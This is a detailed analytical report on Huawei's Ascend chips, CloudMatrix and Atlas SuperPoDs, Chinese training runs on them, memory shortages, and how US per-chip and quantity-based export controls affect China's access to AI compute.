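Huawei can't make a chip as fast as Nvidia's best, so it connects more of its own chips over a fast network. It calls these systems SuperPoDs, and each has hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips that work as one machine. In September 2025, Huawei said it would meet long-term demand with such systems, using manufacturing processes "practically available" to mainland China.

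The fast links connect 8 chips in a server of H100s and 72 in the GB200 NVL72, a rack of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, they connect 384 Ascend 910Cs.

### How CloudMatrix 384 works

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei engineers, describes a system of 48 servers with eight 910Cs each. The servers fill 12 racks, and the switches that connect them fill another four.

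Each server contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to a second layer of switches. That makes 112 links per server and 5,376 in total. The second layer has 112 switch chips with 48 ports each, which is also 5,376, so it can carry everything the servers can send. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3 per cent lower between servers than within one, and that the extra delay is under 1 microsecond.

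Fast links across 16 racks have to be optical, because copper cables can't carry such signals far enough. Huawei's system uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it. Patel and colleagues say its many transceivers and two layers of switches would have made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

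The table compares the two companies' systems, with both computing speeds in PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The ratios come from Patel and colleagues, and the NVL72's computing speed comes from TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*. The last column gives each ratio divided by the number of chips.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | CloudMatrix relative to NVL72 | One 910C relative to one Blackwell |
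|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 | |
| Computing speed | 180 PFLOP/s | 300 PFLOP/s | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| Memory size | | | 3.6 | 0.68 |
| Memory speed | | | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Power | | | 4.1 | 0.77 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix outperforms a single Nvidia NVL72 rack on every measure except power. Two NVL72s together reach 360 PFLOP/s on about half of CloudMatrix's power, but no single fast network connects all 144 of their chips.

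Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips, and that the extra electricity matters little there because the country has since 2011 added as much generating capacity as the whole US grid has.

Huawei's paper indirectly supports the figure of 300 PFLOP/s. In it, Zuo and colleagues report that each 910C processes 6,688 prompt tokens per second, or 4.45 per TFLOP/s. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1,500 TFLOP/s per chip at 8 bits, so presumably 750 at 16 bits and 289 PFLOP/s for the system. By these two estimates, a 910C has 76 to 79 per cent of an H100's peak speed. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so its lead over the 910C is larger than Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest when they call it "marginally more powerful".

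The gap is even wider for a developer who trains in 8 bits, as DeepSeek did with V3. The 910C's 8-bit arithmetic uses whole numbers (INT8), which suit running a finished model better than training, because values vary over a much wider range in training. A developer would normally have to train on the 910C in 16 bits, at well under half of an H100's peak 8-bit speed.

### What the larger network is good for

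The larger network helps most with tensor and expert parallelism. For V3, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts across eight nodes, or 64 chips, and had to work around the slow network between those nodes. CloudMatrix's fast network can hold six groups of that size, so a developer using it would have less need to limit which nodes a token is sent to.

Training on more than 384 chips, the size of one CloudMatrix system, still involves a slower network, because the systems exchange data with one another over a form of Ethernet. A job on 6,144 chips would combine 16 systems and use the slower links mainly for data and pipeline parallelism.

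Zuo and colleagues tested the system only on inference, which means running a finished model. With DeepSeek-R1, they could put one expert on each of 320 dies (a 910C contains two dies). Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with an average of 1,850 for the H800s in DeepSeek's own service.

Huawei presents this as a gain in efficiency, at 1.29 tokens per second for each TFLOP/s. That measure favours the 910C because the H800 has more computing speed than this work needs. The comparison is also between Huawei's own controlled test of the 910C and an H800 service with real users. Still, keeping pace with an H800 at this work is a respectable result for the 910C, and it required heavy communication among hundreds of chips. The result is weaker evidence about training, which needs more arithmetic.

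### The Atlas 950 and 960

Huawei's next SuperPoD, the Atlas 950, holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. DIGITIMES's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026) reported that Huawei would first show it publicly at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. In September, Huawei presented its successor, the Ascend 960 SuperPoD, which places the optical parts close to the chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reports Huawei's claims that the 960 can train models with up to 10 trillion parameters and that the 950 is already in large-scale commercial use.

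Comparisons of these chips with Nvidia's are often wrong. The Ascend 960DT, due in 2027, appears to match the H200 at about 2 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* concludes that it will reach only half the H200's speed. The article lists the H200 at 4 PFLOP/s, which appears to include sparsity, the speed-up from skipping zeros, while Huawei's figures appear to be dense. The H200's TPP of about 16,000 corresponds to 2 PFLOP/s at 8 bits.

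The next table uses dense speeds for Nvidia, calculated from the H200's TPP and the B300's 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The other figures come from the list in Tom's Hardware. The Ascend figures are Huawei's own, and some are for chips that do not exist yet.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | Memory speed | Link speed | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2 PFLOP/s | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 2023 |
| B300 | 4.5 PFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 2025 |
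| Ascend 950DT | 1 PFLOP/s | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | Late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 PFLOP/s | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | Early 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 3.6 PFLOP/s | 14.4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 7.2 PFLOP/s | 38.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2029 |

Huawei is therefore three to four years behind Nvidia in computing speed per chip, and about level in link speed. Nvidia's chips are also improving. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's R200, due in late 2026, will have a memory speed of 19.2 TB/s, twice that of the 960DT.

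The 950DT is a smaller advance on the 910C than its 1,000 TFLOP/s implies, because that figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and is only a third higher than the 910C's 750 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The important change is that the 950 can do 8-bit arithmetic in a format that suits training. Finished chips may also fall short of the announced figures. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the 950PR, a related chip for processing prompts, at 1,784 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, while Tom's Hardware gives 2,000.

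If the links work as Huawei describes, mixture-of-experts training should lose very little time to communication inside an Atlas 950, because the 950DT chips can exchange data while they compute. According to DeepSeek, this overlap can hide all the communication for its larger V4 model if a chip has at most 6.1 TFLOP/s of computing speed for each GB/s of link speed. The 950DT has 1 TFLOP/s per GB/s if Huawei's 2 TB/s counts both directions, as Nvidia's figures do. A B300 has 5 inside its rack, and far more on the slower network outside it.

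Huawei says a full Atlas 950 delivers 8 EFLOP/s (8,000 PFLOP/s) at 8-bit precision, according to Converge Digest. That equals the peak performance of about 4,000 H100s, or of 1,800 B300s in 25 racks, which is small compared with the clusters used for the largest training runs.

Huawei therefore plans to combine SuperPoDs into SuperClusters. The first version would have more than 500,000 chips and 524 EFLOP/s, equivalent to about 64 full Atlas 950s. CGTN (2025), another Chinese state outlet, quotes Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu as saying it would have 2.5 times the scale of xAI's Colossus supercomputer and 1.3 times its computing power. Those ratios imply that each Ascend chip is about half as fast as the average chip in Colossus, which fits the dense figures above.

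Such a cluster could complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in a little over two months if it ran at about 17 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, the share DeepSeek reached when training V3. This estimate leaves out failures, which would interrupt a run on half a million chips every six minutes if they were as frequent per chip as in Llama 3's training. It also assumes that Huawei can make half a million chips for one customer.

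### Pangu Ultra, a dense model on 8,192 Ascends

The best evidence that Ascends can handle pre-training comes from Huawei's own paper, *Pangu Ultra* (2025), which describes training a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

Huawei did this without a SuperPoD, using 8,192 Ascends in ordinary eight-chip nodes. Each chip had 25 GB/s of bandwidth between nodes, half of what DeepSeek's H800s had. Each also had 64 GB of memory, which suggests the chips were 910Bs, the predecessor of the 910C.

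Huawei split every layer across the eight chips of a node and divided the layers into eight pipeline stages. One copy of the model occupied 64 chips, and the cluster held 128 copies. Each copy processed only 16 of the 2,048 sequences in a batch, so under a simple schedule the chips would have been idle for 7 ÷ 23, or 30 per cent, of each step. Like Meta, Huawei used an interleaved schedule, with six slices of the model on each chip. This cut the idle share to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8 per cent, and MFU reached about 43 per cent.

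Further changes raised MFU to over 52 per cent. The most important one for communication between chips is a technique called MC2, which splits each large matrix multiplication and its tensor-parallel communication into small pieces, so that a chip can send one piece while it computes the next. Huawei also merged the steps of attention and several smaller operations, so that chips access memory less often. The gain from 43 to 52 per cent is nine percentage points, or about a fifth more training per day, though *Pangu Ultra* calls it a "9% relative improvement".

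Meta reached 43 per cent of peak with Llama 3 on the same number of H100s. The Ascends' percentage was higher, but their peak is lower. A 910B has one die where the 910C has two. If the 910B's peak is half as high, about 375 TFLOP/s, then 52 per cent is 195 TFLOP/s, compared with 430 for each of Meta's H100s. Huawei would have needed about 2.2 chips to replace one H100, and the whole run would have taken around 11 weeks.

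The finished model did well on Huawei's tests. Its base version scored 85.4 on MMLU, compared with 84.4 for the largest Llama 3 model and 87.1 for DeepSeek-V3. But some scores look odd. The model got 99.0 on HellaSwag, where the other three base models got at most 89.2, and only 61.0 on DROP, a reading test on which the others all got at least 80. The training data included many instructions and exam questions, which may have helped on some tests. The benchmarks matter less here than the fact that the training run finished, which Huawei says it did without sudden jumps in the training error. Huawei is the only source for both.

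### Pangu Ultra MoE

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently on a cluster, and Huawei has had weaker results with one. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 30.0 per cent on about 6,000 Ascends for a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. DeepSeek reached 38.9 per cent with a model of nearly the same size.

Before training, the Pangu team simulated many possible model designs to find one that would run well on Ascend chips. The team says the resulting model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1.

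If these chips also had a peak of 375 TFLOP/s, each delivered about 113 TFLOP/s. Replacing the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would then take between 6,200 and 7,000 of them, depending on how one counts V3's arithmetic. Needing three or more chips to replace one is a large disadvantage, but Huawei has built clusters of well over 7,000 chips. It would take about half as many 910Cs if MFU stayed the same.

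### What happened when DeepSeek tried

Huawei's engineers know the Ascend better than any customer does. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's staff, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. The story appeared four months after *Pangu Ultra*. If both are right, Huawei could complete a training run on its own chips when DeepSeek, one of China's most skilled developers, could not.

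Software probably explains much of the difference. Most training code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and needs rewriting for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. *MindVL* (2025), a paper about training a model for text and images on Ascends, reports that simple conversions are costly and slow. It also lists hardware limits: 64 GB of memory per card, memory bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s and links of only 64 GB/s between cards. *Pangu Ultra* describes a faster dedicated connection within each node, so the 64 GB/s limit may apply only to some servers.

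TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026) reports that a Huawei researcher described CANN as difficult and unstable to use. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that Huawei sends engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to convert their training code. Smaller companies can't expect the same help.

GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), may not have been trained entirely on Huawei chips, although many accounts say it was. Unemployment Labs found traces of Nvidia's Hopper chips in the newest Z.ai model it examined, but this doesn't establish whether GLM-5 was trained on them.

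### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In June 2026, a team that included Huawei said it had used 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) traces the claim to a social media post by the Shenzhen government. According to the post, the cluster had at least 1,000 chips and the training updated all of the model's parameters.

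During training, a developer commonly stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimiser's data. For V4-Pro that comes to about 26 TB, far more than one server can hold. The team must therefore have split the model over many chips and kept them synchronised, which is a real test of part of what a large cluster has to do.

Post-training is a much weaker test of endurance than pre-training. Pre-training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 1,000 910Cs 16 months at an MFU of 30 per cent. Feng doesn't say how many tokens the post-training used, but if it used 10 billion, the same cluster could finish in less than four hours. At Llama 3's failure rate, 1,000 chips run for about two days between interruptions, so a job that short would probably finish without one.

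Numerical errors, such as the rounding differences that Ant Group encountered, also have less time to build up in post-training. Post-training starts from a model that already works, so if it goes wrong, engineers can return to the original weights and lose little work. The same mistake two months into pre-training might waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips.

The June result therefore shows that Ascends can run the training software for a very large model, but not that a cluster of them could have produced V4-Pro from scratch.

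### Plans for DeepSeek V5

DeepSeek seems to be preparing to try again. In September 2026, it released software for the Ascend 950, developed with Huawei's support. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* describes one library for matrix multiplication and another for exchanging data between experts, both with the same interfaces as DeepSeek's Nvidia versions. The two companies also tuned a 128-chip system together.

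DeepSeek ran its published speed tests on an experimental configuration that Huawei supplied. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) notes that these tests of single components do not show how fast a complete model would train. Exame also cites a report by The Information that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and that DeepSeek wants to start training on the 950DT by the end of 2026.

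In November, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing industry sources, reported that DeepSeek would train its V5 model on Ascends (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 would be the main training hardware. If DeepSeek does this and publishes the details, V5 would provide the first strong evidence from outside Huawei about pre-training on Ascends.

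So far, most of DeepSeek's publicly known work on Ascend chips is inference. In December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on them, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports.

### Too few chips and too little memory

Huawei's approach needs large numbers of chips, and the company can't make enough. Xu said in September 2026 that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's report on the 960 series. A month earlier, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that buyers could no longer get that chip.

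Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs, up from over 300 a year earlier. The increase in chips is hard to estimate from these counts because SuperPoDs range in size from 128 chips or fewer to several thousand.

One limit is the supply of logic dies. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's chips on 7-nanometre-class production lines, and Tom's Hardware attributes the shortage to SMIC's failure to expand those lines fast enough. Huawei mostly avoided this problem in the first years. Patel and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the dies for the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs, and that Huawei bought these dies through another company in violation of US sanctions. They put the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs over 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have the peak speed of about 1.1 million H100s.

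High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of it, so one CloudMatrix 384 needs 3,072. Using more chips to make up for slower ones multiplies this demand. To match the computing speed of one NVL72 rack, Huawei needs about 230 of its 910C chips, which carry 1,840 stacks and more than twice the rack's memory.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mainly from Samsung, before the US restricted their export in December 2024. If a 910B takes four stacks, the chips made from TSMC's dies would use 11.6 million. Foreign memory still reached China in 2025 inside cheap chip packages, from which buyers could unsolder it. According to Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, by November 2026 The Information was describing smuggling through Hong Kong and with decoy processors, and Huawei was telling some customers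 to find their own memory.

Because of the shortage, Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent over two months in 2026, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, in late 2026. Reuters' sources, cited in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, say only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips are usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. At those rates, CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. One source said that in tests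 CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

The Ascend 950 uses memory that Huawei designed itself. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) notes that Huawei doesn't reveal who manufactures it, and that no Chinese company can yet produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. A full Atlas 950 needs this memory for 8,192 chips, and the planned SuperCluster would need it for more than half a million.

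## Do per-chip limits restrain a buyer who can buy in quantity?

Per-chip limits make a large cluster much more expensive, but no limit in the 2023 rule stops a buyer who is willing to pay. The harder obstacles are keeping so many chips running as one machine and finding enough of them for sale.

### The price of matching 100,000 H100s

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of about 99 million TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows what it takes to reach the same peak with other chips. It uses server power and median US cloud prices collected by IFP. The first row uses IFP's figures for the H200, which computes as fast as the H100. The A800 row uses IFP's A100 figures. The V100 is a much older Nvidia chip that needs no export licence.

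| Chip | Chips needed | Eight-chip servers | Maximum server power | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 100,000 | 12,500 | 128 MW | $282,000 |
| A800 | 317,000 | 39,600 | 258 MW | $436,000 |
| H20 | 669,000 | 83,600 | 540 to 850 MW (assumed) | No figure |
| V100 | 792,000 | 99,000 | 346 MW | $372,000 |

The H20 range assumes that each H20 server draws at least as much power as an A100 server (6.5 kW) and no more than an H200 server (10.2 kW).

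At these rental prices, a 90-day run would cost about $610 million on H200s and $940 million on A800s. The V100s look cheap because cloud companies charge little for old chips, but nobody could rent 792,000 of them. They also lack the 8-bit arithmetic that would double the H200's speed.

IFP puts the price of an H20 at $11,500, so 669,000 would cost $7.7 billion before servers, network and buildings. Zhong and colleagues' H800 machines cost 2.85 times as much as their H20 machines. If that ratio also holds for single chips, 100,000 H800s would cost $3.3 billion. The A800 cluster's extra 130 MW would add only about $90 million a year in electricity, at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

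These counts assume that every cluster achieves the same share of its peak speed. The next table holds the H100 cluster's MFU at 40 per cent and varies the other cluster's.

| MFU of the other cluster | A800s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 254,000 | 535,000 |
| 40% | 317,000 | 669,000 |
| 30% | 423,000 | 891,000 |
| 20% | 634,000 | 1,337,000 |

The top row is realistic for chips with slow arithmetic and comparatively fast memory, at least in small clusters. In large ones, failures push the numbers up again. Suppose that each failure stops the whole job for 3 minutes (0.05 hours), as with Meta's newest recovery software, and that chips fail as often as they did during Llama 3's training. For N chips:

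Productive chips = N × (1 − N × 0.05 ÷ 50,700)

The 100,000 H100s would do the work of 90,000 that never stop. A cluster of weaker chips does the most work at 507,000 chips, when it spends half of its time on recovery and does the work of about 253,000 uninterrupted chips. Beyond that size, each extra chip reduces the total work done. Even at the peak, the H20s equal only 38,000 uninterrupted H100s and the A800s 80,000, so neither could match the H100 cluster at any size.

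At the lower failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, about 390,000 A800s would be enough, but still no number of H20s would be. Failures may not rise in strict proportion to the number of chips, and a developer can change the training method. With DiLoCo, for instance, a failure need only stop one group of chips. A buyer of 669,000 H20s would probably have to use such a method and accept any loss of quality it causes at that scale.

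### Why a fixed limit bites harder each year

The doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found implies that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs grows by 62 per cent a year. Under a fixed per-chip limit, the number of limited chips needed to replace one top chip grows at the same rate.

The extra cost grows more slowly because top chips also become more expensive. Their release prices double about every 5 years and their power consumption about every 15. If the limited chip keeps its price and power, the buyer's disadvantage grows by these factors:

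| Years after the start | Chips needed | Chip cost | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 9.0 |

A manufacturer can make the limited chip somewhat cheaper or more efficient over time, but the density limit restricts this because it keeps the manufacturer from cutting costs by shrinking the die.

All of this holds only if BIS doesn't change the limit. Allowing H200 exports reduced the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one China could buy from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and the trend in speed continued, the gap would return to 23.6-fold in about four years.

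### How IFP arrives at 50 per cent

IFP, which opposes selling H200s to China in large numbers, estimated in December 2025 that Chinese developers could use the chips to build training clusters as powerful as the best American ones for about 50 per cent more money. It compared an H200 cluster with a B300 cluster of equal 8-bit speed.

The B300 server reaches 36 PFLOP/s and rents for $41.24 an hour. The H200 server reaches 16 PFLOP/s and rents for $22.58. Matching the B300 cluster therefore takes 2.25 times as many H200 servers. IFP assumes that purchase prices are in the same proportion as rents and that networking costs the same per chip in both clusters. From Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters, it takes typical shares for servers, network and energy. The calculation then runs roughly as follows:

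| Part of the cost | Share in the B300 cluster | H200 cost relative to B300 | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 = 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Network | 19% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 10% | 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 = 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.45 |

The result is 45 per cent, which is close enough to IFP's own figure, because IFP also allows for the extra layers of switches in a larger network and calls its numbers high-level estimates.

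A B300 has 15 times the H20's 8-bit speed and, on Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, about 4.6 times its price. By the same method, an H20 cluster would therefore cost roughly six times as much as a B300 cluster. Nearly half of that cost is networking, which the method assumes is equally expensive per chip for both. This probably overstates the H20 cluster's cost, since several slow chips can share a network card. If networking instead cost the same per unit of computing speed, the H20 cluster would still cost about three times as much. Letting China buy H200s at normal prices would thus reduce the surcharge from between 200 and 500 per cent to about 50 per cent.

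Much of the remaining uncertainty is about number formats. The B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, and the H200 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic. If developers learn to train in 4 bits throughout, the H200 cluster would cost more than four times as much as the B300 cluster. When IFP wrote, industry experts told it that no company was yet using the extra 4-bit speed for training.

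The estimate also assumes that buyers can get H200s at American prices, which they can't in China. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report of November 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If servers cost three times what IFP assumed, the H200 cluster would cost about 3.2 times as much as the B300 cluster.

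### Does better software make the limits pointless?

*Whack-a-Chip* makes the strongest case that per-chip limits become less effective over time. BIS sets a fixed performance limit for the hardware, but what a developer can do with that hardware keeps changing. Gupta and colleagues argue that shorter number formats, mixtures of experts and software that spreads a model over many chips make old chips increasingly useful. They see American university labs, which can't get the best chips either, as an early sign of how Chinese developers will cope.

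Nvidia's drivers stopped RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly with each other, which made them worse for training. The restriction existed only in software, and in 2024 the startup Tiny Corp published modified drivers that removed it.

The usual reply is that better software helps everyone. A developer with H100s can use the same mixture-of-experts design and training library, so the H20's owner still needs almost seven times as many chips. Software can even widen the gap, since most of the benefit of an advance such as 4-bit training would go to owners of Blackwells. The H800 was the exception, because software could work around its slow links.

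Which side is right depends on what the controls are for. If they are meant to keep China behind the United States, only the relative cost matters, and shared software leaves it mostly unchanged. But the absolute cost matters if the aim is to keep China from building a system with a particular military use, and in that case Gupta and colleagues have a good point. If, as supposed earlier, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 669,000 H20s today would take about 74,000 in two years, so a chip limit could delay such a model but not prevent it for long.

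### A tax on scale

Many defenders of the controls would accept that a rich buyer can get around a chip limit, but they see the limit as a tax. A company that needs a few hundred chips hardly notices it, while one that wants a cluster for the largest training runs has to pay billions more and find several times as many chips.

IFP's argument is more about quantity than the speed of a single chip. It writes that once buyers can network chips in similar ways, per-chip measures have "limited strategic relevance", and what matters is performance per dollar. It estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how much China would spend, how many chips Nvidia could make and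 whether 4-bit arithmetic becomes common.

Per-chip limits also give buyers a reason to evade them. After the 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800, a Chinese company that wanted a fast Nvidia chip on its own premises had to use its existing stock, get one of the rare licences or buy on the black market. Prices show that smuggling has not made the controls worthless. In the United States, renting a B300 server costs 1.8 times as much as renting an H200 server, by IFP's figures. CNA's source put the price of a Blackwell server in China at more than 20 million yuan, over three times that of an H200 server. If those servers also hold eight chips each, the same amount of computing power costs more from Blackwells than from H200s in China, but less in the United States.

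Supporters of chip sales to China argue that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made that argument for months before the policy changed. In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in an agency press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

IFP had already replied that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing domestic ones. It also predicted that Beijing would protect Huawei's market whatever Washington did. That prediction held more strongly than IFP expected, since it had thought Chinese companies would buy many H200s, which Beijing had not restricted at the time.

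### The January 2026 rule counts chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps a test for the single chip, with its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, and adds a limit on the total. For each product, an exporter has to show that:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to customers in the United States

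Nvidia's exports of a product to China are limited to half the total TPP of that product bought by American customers between its launch and the date of the licence application. Since all H200s have the same TPP, this amounts to a count of chips. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could export up to 500,000 to China. The limit stops growing when American customers move on to newer chips.

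This is a real change from judging chips one at a time, but it doesn't limit the size of a cluster. In the example, the permitted exports would supply five clusters of 100,000 chips, and the formula would let one company buy all the chips. BIS can set tighter quantities in individual licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's allowance is understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. A full allowance has the same peak speed as the cluster of 100,000 H100s.

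The new rule brings back interconnect bandwidth as a reporting requirement but sets no maximum. The exporter has to state each chip's bandwidth, which BIS defines much as it did in 2022, and an independent American laboratory has to confirm it on a sample from each shipment.

Exports must also not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. The exporter must rule out military users and list any remote users from China and six other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to pass on models trained on the chips to users not named in the application.

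Exports from third countries still face a presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes a 25 per cent duty that President Trump imposed at the same time on imports of chips with similar specifications. If the duty raised the price of a whole H200 server by a quarter, the surcharge in the calculation above would rise from 45 to 67 per cent.

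The November 2026 rule on remote access also counts total computing power, but in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts providing Chinese companies with more computing power than it allows without a licence. The rule's legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law to change this.

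### How many H200s arrived

For months, hardly any H200s reached China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in mid-July. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. By November, several large internet companies had about that many, according to CNA.

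At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 10,000 H200s could do the pre-training arithmetic for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about a month. A run of Grok 4's estimated size would take them more than four and a half years.

CNA's sources said that another 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster, so these chips had already passed the American controls if Nvidia shipped them there under licence. The Chinese government kept them out of mainland data centres. The Information had reported in July that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training only, because officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

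The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this total covers all licensed Hopper products. Even at $20,000 per chip, it would pay for only 120,000 H200s, and Nvidia can't have sold many in earlier quarters if deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia or its partners may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the sources' number may be too high.

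On 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying that China had already been refusing most deliveries. The formal cap of 50 per cent has therefore had little chance to limit sales.

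### An order for three million weaker cards

Chinese companies have meanwhile tried to buy weaker chips in large numbers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed orders for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that Nvidia is allowed to export, at about $11,400 each, according to another Reuters report, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (The Indian Express, October 2026). They want the cards mainly for running trained models.

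They could have bought four times the 669,000 H20s in the first table with that money, if the chips had been for sale. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia* reports that Chinese companies at first showed little interest in weaker chips because they hoped for looser rules.

The companies may get only a small part of what they ordered. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million cards, while one source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Another said that partners might receive 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested. For the three companies, that would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. If each card has a TPP just under 4,800, the 2023 limit for workstation chips, the cards together would have the peak speed of 45,000 to 90,000 H100s. However, they would lack the fast links needed to train a large model efficiently.

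The shortage is partly Nvidia's choice. From 2027, Nvidia will probably use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of datacentre chips, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung. A Chinese company that tries to replace a few fast chips with many slow ones therefore competes with American buyers of the fast chips for the same production lines.
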